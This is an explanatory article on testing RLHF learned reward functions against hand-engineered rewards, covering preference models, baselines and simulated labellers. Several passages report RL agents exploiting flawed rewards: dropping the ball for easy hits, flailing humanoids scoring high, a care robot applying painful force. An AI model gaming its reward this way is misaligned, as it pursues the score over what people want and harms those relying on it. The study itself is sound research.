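# Evaluating learned reward functions against hand-engineered rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

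## How a learned reward is tested on a task whose reward is known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People look at samples of the system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A neural network learns from those choices to score behaviour, which makes it a learned reward function, and the system then trains to earn higher scores. If the network scores bad behaviour highly, the system will pursue it, so researchers need a way to measure how good the network is.

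In games and simulated robotics, researchers often use a task that already has a scoring rule. They hide the rule during training, so the system learns from judgements alone, and then use the rule to score the result. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluating a reward by the performance of the agent it trains as a widely adopted practice.

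### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each time step, it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Everything it acts on is its environment. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The reward function calculates the reward from the situation and the action.

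Take the task of balancing a pole on a cart. A hinge joins the pole to the cart, the cart runs along a track, and the agent pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole from falling. An attempt fails when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart runs off the end. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests a reward of +1 for every time step without a failure. One attempt is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so an agent that keeps the pole up for 200 steps earns a return of 200. Often the sum discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

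$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three successful steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

A reward function that a task's designers program by hand, like that +1, is an engineered reward (papers also call it the true or ground-truth reward). Most tasks require more design decisions than the pole task. Hopper, a standard benchmark, is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, its reward is a fixed bonus for every step on which the robot's height and joint angles stay within set limits, plus a term for forward speed, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques at the joints. Each part and each weight is a designer's guess about what good hopping is. According to the textbook chapter, rewards must "truly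 indicate what we want accomplished". Its example is a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces, which might learn to take them and lose the game.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many goals are hard to program by hand as a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which. A person can still watch two attempts and say which went better. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

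The raw material is a pair of short clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each a sequence of observations and actions. The learned reward $\hat r$ is a neural network that gives a number to every observation and action, and adding these numbers up over a clip gives the clip's total. To connect totals with human choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers the first clip

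$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose the network's rewards sum to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

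Fitting the reward means changing the network until its predictions agree with the recorded choices. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big( \mu \ln p + (1 - \mu) \ln (1 - p) \big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons so far. For each one, $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $\mu$ encodes the person's actual answer. It is 1 if they chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose the first clip. If they chose the second, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training will push the two totals towards each other and eventually past each other. If the totals were 4 and 2 instead, the prediction would rise to 0.88, and the loss when the person chose the first clip would fall to 0.13.

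People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, however far apart the totals are. Without these limits, a single misclick on an obvious pair could dominate the fit.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the agent on it. A return of 500 under a learned reward can't be compared with a return of 500 under an engineered one, so anyone comparing two agents has to score both under the same reward function.

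The formula and the loss have lasted. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, use both, almost unchanged, for robot locomotion and manipulation.

### The 2017 test, step by step

Christiano and colleagues ran their test on eight simulated robotics tasks, including Hopper and a version of the pole on a cart, and on seven Atari games. Each task and game had an engineered reward, which for the Atari games was the score.

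In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the researchers hid the known reward from the agent, along with other signals that could reveal it. Standard robotics tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, and the researchers found that these endings carry information about the task even when the agent sees no reward. They replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of the game. They also blacked out the score on the screen and, in the driving game Enduro, the speedometer. Finally, they removed the penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards, because a person watching a video can't see torque.

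Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and pairs marked "can't tell" were left out of the data. For Hopper, the main criterion in the instructions was movement to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each robotics run used 700 human comparisons and each Atari run used 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time per experiment.

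Reward and agent trained at the same time. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, describe three processes running in parallel:

- The agent acts in the environment and updates its policy to earn more of the current learned reward.
- Pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour go to a person for comparison.
- The reward network trains on all the answers collected so far, and the agent gets the updated version.

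For the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came at the start, from an untrained agent moving at random, and the rate of comparisons fell as training went on. To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent out the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation and report that it worsened performance on some tasks. The resulting agent is a co-trained agent, meaning that it learned from a reward that was updated during training using clips of the agent's own behaviour.

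Finally, Christiano and colleagues used the hidden reward to score the agent's behaviour at each stage of training, and plotted the scores as a curve. The curve shows both the final return, which is the level the agent has reached when the training budget runs out, and the learning speed, which is how much training it needed to reach a given level. On the same axes, they plotted a baseline agent trained directly on the engineered reward.

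"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives its goal as "not to outperform but rather to do nearly as well as RL", meaning ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward, while using much scarcer feedback. Its results were close to that baseline on the robotics tasks and mixed on the Atari games.

A person's preferences are *generated by* a reward function $r$ if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward under $r$. An agent that has learned to satisfy such preferences should collect a lot of reward under $r$, and anyone who knows $r$ can check whether it does. This check is impossible when nobody knows $r$. Christiano and colleagues also trained the Hopper robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. No benchmark reward existed for backflips, so they could only watch the agent and publish the video. They say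 the method is meant for tasks like this one, where the reward is unknown. They first test it on tasks with a known reward because performance on those tasks can be measured.

### Three jobs for one reward function

The 2017 experiments use the same engineered reward function for three purposes, which makes the purposes easy to confuse.

Alongside the human runs, Christiano and colleagues ran versions that used the engineered reward to answer the comparisons. A program compared the two clips and immediately chose whichever had earned more reward. These answers are called synthetic labels, while answers from people watching the clips are called human labels. In Atari games, where points are rare, both clips often had a reward of zero, and the program declared a tie.

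The baseline agent also trains on the engineered reward, which it receives at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Every curve shows return under the engineered reward, so all agents are judged by the same standard, whether they learned from people, synthetic labels or the engineered reward itself.

Later experiments differ in where the preference labels come from and how the task's known reward is used. The walking-robot experiment in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its labels from the task's own reward, with the simulated labeller's error rate set to zero, and reports the undiscounted sum of that same reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people supply the preferences, each annotator's answers train a separate reward model, and the environment's default reward is used only as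 an upper bound on performance. For *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues wanted a benchmark that researchers could run quickly, which ruled out human labellers, but they thought a labeller with perfect knowledge of the engineered reward was unrealistic. Their simulated teachers start from the engineered reward and depart from it in a range of irrational ways.

### What the test invites people to conclude

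The test procedure does not settle how to interpret the final score. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) learn rewards from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In a footnote to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, they remark that the evaluation of rewards "is not well defined in the literature".

Suppose that on the pole task an agent trained on the +1 reward keeps the pole up for 200 steps, and an agent trained on a learned reward keeps it up for 190. Most readers will conclude from the similar scores that the learned reward is good, meaning that an agent trained on it will do what people wanted. That conclusion depends on four premises.

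1. *The engineered reward expresses the goal.* Both scores are counts of engineered reward. A score of 190 is good news about the learned reward only if steps with the pole up are what people were after.
2. *Both agents were equally well trained.* The 200 stands for what an agent can achieve when it has the right reward. It can do so only if the baseline's algorithm, settings and training budget gave it as good a chance as the other agent had.
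3. *The score is due to the learned reward and nothing else.* The agent has to have learned to balance the pole because the learned reward favours balancing, and owe nothing to clues in the environment or to the particular history of questions and updates that it went through during training.
4. *The test environment resembles the place of use.* The agent earned its 190 on one cart, one track and one range of starting positions. The conclusion is about what the reward will do when somebody relies on it, possibly on a task for which no engineered reward exists.

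## Is the engineered reward the right standard?

On the pole task, a higher return means that the pole stayed up longer, which hardly anyone would dispute was the goal. Most engineered rewards are less reliable measures of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in those, but can't foresee the rest. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a programmed reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interprets it in the context in which the designer wrote it. On that view, a return under the engineered reward measures how well an agent agrees with one piece of evidence about the goal. If that evidence is misleading, a good learned reward can score worse than a bad one.

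### Costs that a video does not show

To see how an invisible penalty, like Hopper's torque penalty, affects the test, suppose a walking robot can learn two gaits and its engineered reward is speed minus a torque penalty.

| | Speed | Torque cost | Engineered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Gait B | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

Judges who see only speed prefer gait A. A learned reward that fits their answers perfectly also ranks A first, so an agent trained on it walks with gait A and scores 8 on the engineered reward. The baseline agent, trained on the engineered reward, finds gait B and scores 8.5. The first agent therefore scores half a point lower, about 6%, even though its reward matches the judges' preferences. Collecting more comparisons won't close the gap, because the judges will keep preferring A. Synthetic labels would favour B, so human labels would look worse than synthetic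 ones however careful the judges were.

Deleting the torque penalty, as Christiano and colleagues did, changes the scores in the example to 10 and 9, so the judges' preference matches the standard again. The comparison is now fair but no longer tests anything about torque. That doesn't matter if the penalty was only there to keep training stable. But if it represented motor wear and wasted electricity, gait B really was better, and the half point correctly showed that people watching videos can't account for everything the robot's owner cares about.

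Video can hide problems much more serious than motor wear. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes reward functions as code, and some of its tasks involve simulated care robots. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well under the engineered reward, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a human judge might also have approved of the robot's behavior. The robot scored poorly on a second programmed measure in the same simulator, which was meant to reflect human preferences.

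### What annotators want and what the game counts

People may also see everything relevant and still want something other than the score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had contractors compare clips of Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where the character dies easily. Dying doesn't lower the score, but the annotators penalized it anyway. The learned reward reflected this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned rewards sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offers an easy hit. In all three games, human labels produced clearly lower scores than synthetic labels.

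Disagreement between the annotators and the score doesn't mean the score was wrong. Ibarz and colleagues think the annotators were trying to help by rewarding steps that looked useful on the way to a good score. Nobody wanted an agent that avoids death by doing nothing or drops the ball on purpose, so these agents deserved their low scores despite the disagreement. In Montezuma's Revenge, disagreement was only part of the problem. Annotators also made random mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, and this game is unusually sensitive to them. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four causes of failure, including a mismatch of aims, and the return alone doesn't show which one is at work.

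In the driving game Enduro, the score would be the wrong standard for one of the two goals Christiano and colleagues set. They used the same environment for both goals and changed only the instructions to the judges. In the main experiment, contractors were to favour clips in which the agent passed as many cars as possible. In a separate experiment, the goal was to stay level with the other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent drove almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the episode. An agent that does this well will get a mediocre score, because the score rises with overtaking.

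Instructions can shift the goal on a standard task as well. The contractors were told to judge Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, first on whether it stood upright, and to use its speed to the right only to break ties. The engineered reward gave a bonus for staying upright but didn't put it ahead of speed.

### Rewards fitted to a training algorithm

Designers rarely get a reward right on the first try. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. The adjustments serve both to express the task and to help one particular algorithm learn it quickly. Booth and colleagues suspected that the finished reward would therefore suit that algorithm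 and not others.

They tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The task measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this world assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

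Booth and colleagues took 5,196 such reward functions, trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task measure. Then they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the two rankings. Between rankings from two learning rates, it was 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards written by people gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of those rewards, an agent trained with one algorithm earned a total of about 232,000 and an agent trained with another earned about 100, so the second agent never learned the task.

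These totals cover performance over all of training, so a reward can rank low because agents learn from it slowly or because it leads them to the wrong behaviour. The experiment shows that a reward's success depends heavily on what it is paired with, but it doesn't measure how often designers describe the task wrongly.

In a second study by the same researchers, thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some placements of the food and water, usually because they had scored each situation by how good it looked on its own. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being both. Rewards add up over time, so the best plan under this reward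 is to stand at the water and drink forever. Overfitting was also common. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

One hour on a toy problem may be a harsh test of designers, but published rewards, which have had more time and more readers, have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Such hints are usually sensible but sometimes harmful. For example, the penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

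Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. One is whether it agrees with people in cases where nearly everyone thinks one drive is better than another. Another is whether it accepts the same risks that people accept. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reward that gets risk wrong. The reward is 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Driving beats parking under this reward as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Most of the published driving rewards failed the checks on hints, agreement and risk, and on some of these checks all of them failed.

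If an engineered reward includes hints about how to behave, using it as the standard for testing learned rewards also scores agents on whether they follow those hints. For example, if the reward penalizes lane changes, an agent trained on human comparisons might change lanes whenever a good driver would and lose points each time. Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers write down the true objective separately from any hints and report the return under both. Readers could then see whether an agent lost points for driving badly or for ignoring the hints.

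### Why synthetic labels escape the problem

There is a good reply to these objections, but it applies only to the half of the experiments that use synthetic labels. In those, the engineered reward is the goal by definition. In the example of the two gaits, the labelling program counts torque and chooses B. If a driving reward penalises lane changes, the labels penalise them too. Even a silly reward would work, because the experiments test whether a method can recover a given function from comparisons.

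Researchers can't stipulate what the people in a human-label experiment want. These people answer based on a short instruction, a video and their own idea of good play, without using the engineered reward. A low score on that reward may therefore mean that the method failed to learn what they wanted, or that it succeeded and they wanted something else. Researchers could tell the contractors to follow the engineered reward exactly, but the contractors would then only be doing the program's job more slowly and with more errors. Success with synthetic labels also doesn't guarantee success with human ones, since human preferences may not follow any function as tidy as a benchmark reward.

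A high score with human labels is more reassuring, since an agent pursuing a different goal would seldom earn one by accident, but it can happen if the engineered reward has a loophole. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained 67 agents on the walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-shaped robot. Nine earned more than 75% of the engineered reward, yet human raters found the movement of all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also scripted two behaviours, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

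### Letting the engineered reward compete

Another approach is to test the engineered reward instead of treating it as the standard. One agent trains on the engineered reward, another trains on the alternative, and both are scored on a separate measure of task performance. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used this design on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards are code written by the language model GPT-4, not learned from preference comparisons, but the same scoring would work for learned rewards.

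The search for a reward goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, with the reward removed, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. An agent trains on each candidate that runs without errors, and the task measure, called $F$, scores the trained agent.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate along with a summary of how its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates.

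The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so a task could have up to 400 candidates. $F$ is simpler than the rewards. For the pole on a cart, it is the time until failure, and for a running humanoid, it is the progress made at each step. For 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands, it is nearly always a yes-or-no check, such as whether a pot is within a set distance of its target.

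Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. One trained on Eureka's reward, one on the reward that came with the task, written by the researchers who designed it, and one directly on $F$. They call the last one "Sparse", because a measure like $F$ often gives an agent little to learn from. On the nine tasks that don't involve paired hands, $F$ comes in different units, so they converted the results to a normalised score:

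$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

Each term is the value of $F$ that the agent achieved. Suppose the agent trained on $F$ scores 2, the agent trained on the human-written reward scores 6 and Eureka's agent scores 8. Eureka's normalised score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, and the human-written reward's is 1. A reward that works no better than $F$ itself gets 0.

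Eureka reports that its rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%. The 83% seems to count ties as wins, since Eureka matched or exceeded the human-written reward on 24 tasks, made up of all nine with normalised scores and 15 of the 20 with paired hands. A few tasks where the human-written reward barely improves on Sparse can also raise the average gain a good deal, because the formula divides by that improvement. For example, with scores of 5.9 for Sparse, 6 for the human-written reward and 6.2 for Eureka, the normalised score is 3, although Eureka's lead is only 0.2.

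The comparison favoured each side in a different way. Every agent used training settings that the benchmark's designers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which worked against Eureka. But Eureka's reward was chosen from hundreds of candidates by its score on $F$, which was also used to evaluate the final agents, while the human-written rewards were not selected this way. The reported figures also use the best snapshot of the agent from each training run, so they measure neither final return nor learning speed.

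Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively yet did much better on the task. This result matters most for choosing a standard, because judging the rewards by their similarity to the engineered reward would have ruled them out.

Task measures also have faults. A success check shows whether the pot arrived, but not what happened on the way. It also depends on someone describing the task correctly. The official description of DoorCloseInward, which Ma and colleagues passed on word for word, contradicts the task's name by calling for "a closed door to be opened".

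### People as the standard

Christiano and colleagues judged by eye both their backflipping robot and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot that learned to move forward on one leg. They had supplied the training comparisons for both themselves, so their approval of the results is weak evidence. The published videos let other people judge, but nobody reported a tally of their judgments.

Ma and colleagues ran a small version of the missing study. They suspected that $F$ might not match what people want from a running humanoid, so they had a person watch the robot and describe what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people uninvolved in the work then watched videos, in random order, of the revised runner and the one Eureka had optimised for $F$. Fifteen preferred the revised runner, which had a steadier gait. It was about a quarter slower (5.58 against 7.53), so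 it would have lost clearly under $F$.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares human ratings with benchmark scores. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how fully each one had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like pressing a button, but only 0.36 on the care-robot tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. It is easy to see whether a button has been pressed, but harder to judge the contact forces in the care-robot tasks or the forward speed of a HumanoidBench robot with a poor gait. A low correlation doesn't show whether the ratings or the scores are wrong. Both had flaws here, since the raters couldn't see the contact forces and the HumanoidBench rewards had loopholes.

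The two raters agreed well on whether an agent had completed its task (correlation 0.83), but less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom helped create the benchmark, but they suggest that human judgement is a better standard for task completion than for natural movement.

Muslimani and colleagues use human judgement to test the reward function itself, without training an agent on it. A person ranks examples of behaviour, and the same examples are ranked by their return under the reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau, measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It doesn't need an engineered reward as a reference, so it works for engineered rewards as well as learned ones. In a study with 11 practitioners who had to choose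 between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, seeing the coefficient led to a 41% increase in how often they picked a reward that trained good agents. But the coefficient is only as good as the person's ranking. Someone who ranked gaits A and B from video would put A first. A reward that ignored torque would then get 1, and the engineered reward, which counts torque, would get −1.

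## Baselines and the source of error each one isolates

When an agent trained on a learned reward scores badly, the score alone doesn't show what went wrong. Ibarz and colleagues, whose Atari agents learned from comparisons and from recordings of expert play, list four possible causes:

- The reward network fits its labels badly.
- The agent fails to earn much of the learned reward.
- The annotators make mistakes and mislabel clips.
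- The annotators want something other than the game's score.

Synthetic labels rule out human labelers' mistakes and differing aims, because a program computes each label from the hand-engineered reward. If the agent still performs poorly, the problem lies in the fit of the learned reward function or in the agent's training. Other baselines also help locate the source of error, by removing a possible cause or deliberately adding one.

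| Baseline | What the agent learns from | What the baseline helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Nothing | The score of an untrained agent |
| Constant reward | The same number at every step | The score that the environment, data and algorithm produce without a useful reward |
| Imitation | Demonstrations by an expert | What the learned reward adds to the demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning on the engineered reward | The engineered reward at every step | An agent that can't learn the task even from the right reward |
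| Regression onto the engineered reward | A network fitted to the engineered totals of clips | The loss from replacing the reward with a network fitted to a limited number of clips |
| Synthetic labels | A network fitted to faultless comparisons | The loss from knowing which clip is better but not by how much |
| Synthetic labels with added errors | A network fitted to comparisons with some answers flipped | The cost of labelling mistakes |
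| Human labels | A network fitted to people's comparisons | Differing aims, after allowing for mistakes |

### Separating the agent from the reward

In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues got poor results with synthetic labels, but the learned reward wasn't responsible. Their algorithm, A3C, also struggled when it trained on the game's own score, because an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car. When Ibarz and colleagues later used a different algorithm, DQN, with a similar number of labels, the score rose from 0 to about 1,600. The same change of algorithm lowered the score in Beamrider, a shooting game, from 10,000 to 3,000.

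Readers can make this diagnosis only if somebody has trained an agent on the engineered reward, and many experiments leave that baseline out. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a method that plans ahead and seeks out situations where its networks' predictions are uncertain. They simulate the labels from the true reward and compare four preference-based methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Averaged over training, their method succeeds 97.8% of the time at closing a door and 29.9% at hammering, compared with 14.8% at hammering for the best rival. Readers can use these figures to rank the four methods, but can't tell from them whether the hammering reward was poor or the agent would have struggled with any reward.

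Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared a learned reward with the true reward while holding the agent fixed. The agent first learned a family of policies from recorded behaviour without any reward, and a reward function was then used to select one of them. On two tasks with a simulated walking robot, the policy selected with a network fitted to preference comparisons earned a much lower return than the one selected with the true reward. Both selections used the same trained agent, so the gap comes from the reward. The network's predicted rewards also bunched towards the middle of the range, so it missed much of the difference between good and bad steps.

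### Regression onto the engineered reward

Ibarz and colleagues question whether the usual baseline is fair. An agent trained on the engineered reward receives it at every step, while their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. They suggest that a fair baseline would receive the reward on only 1% of its steps, and they expect it would do very badly.

Regression is a more useful compromise. It takes the same kind of short clips, tells the network each clip's engineered total, and lets the network fill in the reward everywhere else. Christiano and colleagues ran this version under the name "target", with mean squared error as the loss. For a single clip $\sigma$, the squared error is

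$$\Big( \sum \hat r(\sigma) - \sum r(\sigma) \Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the engineered reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. If the true total is 3 and the network predicts 3.5, the squared error is 0.25.

On the robotics tasks, regression on the clips' total rewards did much worse than learning from synthetic comparisons, even though total rewards contain all the information in a comparison and more. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the right order. In the Atari games, they clipped the rewards so that the network effectively predicted only their sign. The two methods gave clearly different results there, but neither was consistently better. A regression baseline therefore measures the loss from having a limited number of clips only if the regression itself works well.

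### Imitation and random play

Imitation is an important baseline when a method uses demonstrations as well as comparisons, because the demonstrations alone might account for the whole score. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues beat pure imitation in eight of nine games, all except Private Eye, where even an agent with access to the score has difficulty beating imitation. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress, so the learned reward was useful there only in combination with demonstrations.

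A random policy's score sets the bottom of the scale. Suppose a random policy scores 600, the agent trained on human labels scores 700, and the agent trained on the engineered reward scores 1000. Training on human labels gained 100 points over random, which is 25% of the 400 gained by training on the engineered reward. Dividing 700 by 1000 would give 70%, because it counts the 600 points a random policy scores without training.

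### Reading a ladder of scores

Suppose a researcher runs the main baselines on one task and gets these returns.

| Run | Return | Drop from the run above |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered reward | 1000 | |
| Regression onto the engineered reward | 950 | 50 |
| Synthetic labels | 900 | 50 |
| Human labels | 700 | 200 |

Replacing the engineered reward with a fitted network lowers the score by 50 points. Training the network on comparisons instead of totals lowers it by another 50. Having people make the comparisons instead of the program lowers it by the remaining 200, which could be due to mistakes or differing aims.

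To divide the 200 points, the researcher can estimate how often the annotators make mistakes, say on 10% of pairs, and train another agent on synthetic labels with 10% of the answers flipped. If that agent scores 840, random mistakes account for 60 points. The other 140 reflect differing aims and anything else that distinguishes people from a program. Christiano and colleagues note that different contractors on the same run may judge by different standards, and that contractors work at uneven rates, so their labels can pile up in one stage of the agent's behaviour. They also note that short clips can be confusing to judge in the game Q*bert.

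The drops add up to 300 because each is the difference between a run's score and that of the run above it. Removing one cause would not necessarily recover exactly the points attributed to it. Mistakes account for 60 points, but more careful answers might not raise the score. If the annotators prefer the faster but wasteful gait A from the earlier example, more careful answers will only teach that gait more reliably, and the score could fall. The effect of mistakes also depends on the number of labels, since errors that average out over 5,000 comparisons can spoil a reward fitted to 200.

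Human labels can even do better than synthetic ones, as they did on the four-legged Ant task, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot helped the learner. In the 2017 experiments, each curve for human labels came from one run, while the curves for synthetic labels averaged five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the Atari games. A gap of 200 points between an average and a single run may therefore be partly due to chance.

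### Simulated teachers that make errors

Flipping 10% of the answers imitates one human failing. For their benchmark B-Pref, Lee and colleagues wrote a labelling program that can imitate several. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^1\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^2\big)}$$

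Here $r_t^1$ and $r_t^2$ are the engineered rewards at step $t$ of the two clips, and $H$ is the length of a clip. The number $\beta$ controls consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the better clip every time. The factor $\gamma$ controls how much the early part of a clip counts. The perfect teacher, Oracle, has unlimited $\beta$ and $\gamma = 1$. Each of the others changes one thing:

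- Stoc has $\beta = 1$, so it often errs when the clips are close and seldom when they are far apart.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, however obvious they are.
- Myopic has $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts about a third as much as one at the end.
- Skip gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum total.
- Equal declares a tie if the totals are close.

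The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the engineered reward. When two clips have total rewards of 3 and 2, Stoc picks the better one 73% of the time. If the designers had multiplied every reward by ten, the totals would be 30 and 20 and Stoc would almost never err, although the task would be the same. Results with Stoc are therefore hard to compare across tasks.

Lee and colleagues report a normalised return, which is the average return of the preference-trained agent divided by that of a baseline agent trained on the engineered reward. If the preference-trained agent averages 700 and the baseline agent averages 1000, the normalised return is 0.7. The formula doesn't subtract the score of a random policy, so an agent that has learned nothing can still score well above zero. To keep the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave the baseline agent the same reward-free practice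 at the start of training as the preference-trained agents.

"B-Pref: Benchmarking Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning" tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. PEBBLE, which rescores all of the agent's past experience whenever the reward network changes, usually beat PrefPPO, an updated version of the method from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017). Both did fairly well when the labels were correct. Both often did badly with labels from Stoc, a simulated teacher that chooses at random but favors the behavior with higher reward, and from Mistake, which reverses a random fraction of its labels. Smoothing the labels, a standard remedy for noisy data, didn't help.

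On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better agents than Oracle did. Oracle always picks one clip as better, even when the two differ only slightly, and a network trained on such labels may learn distinctions that don't matter. So perfect labels don't always produce the best agent, and an agent trained on human labels could beat one trained on Oracle's because people are willing to rate two clips as equal.

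These teachers are good for studying mistakes, ties and short memory, but none of them imitates a person who wants something else, such as a driver who cares more about comfort than speed. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses them, adapted to a setting where a user approves or rejects a single clip instead of comparing two.

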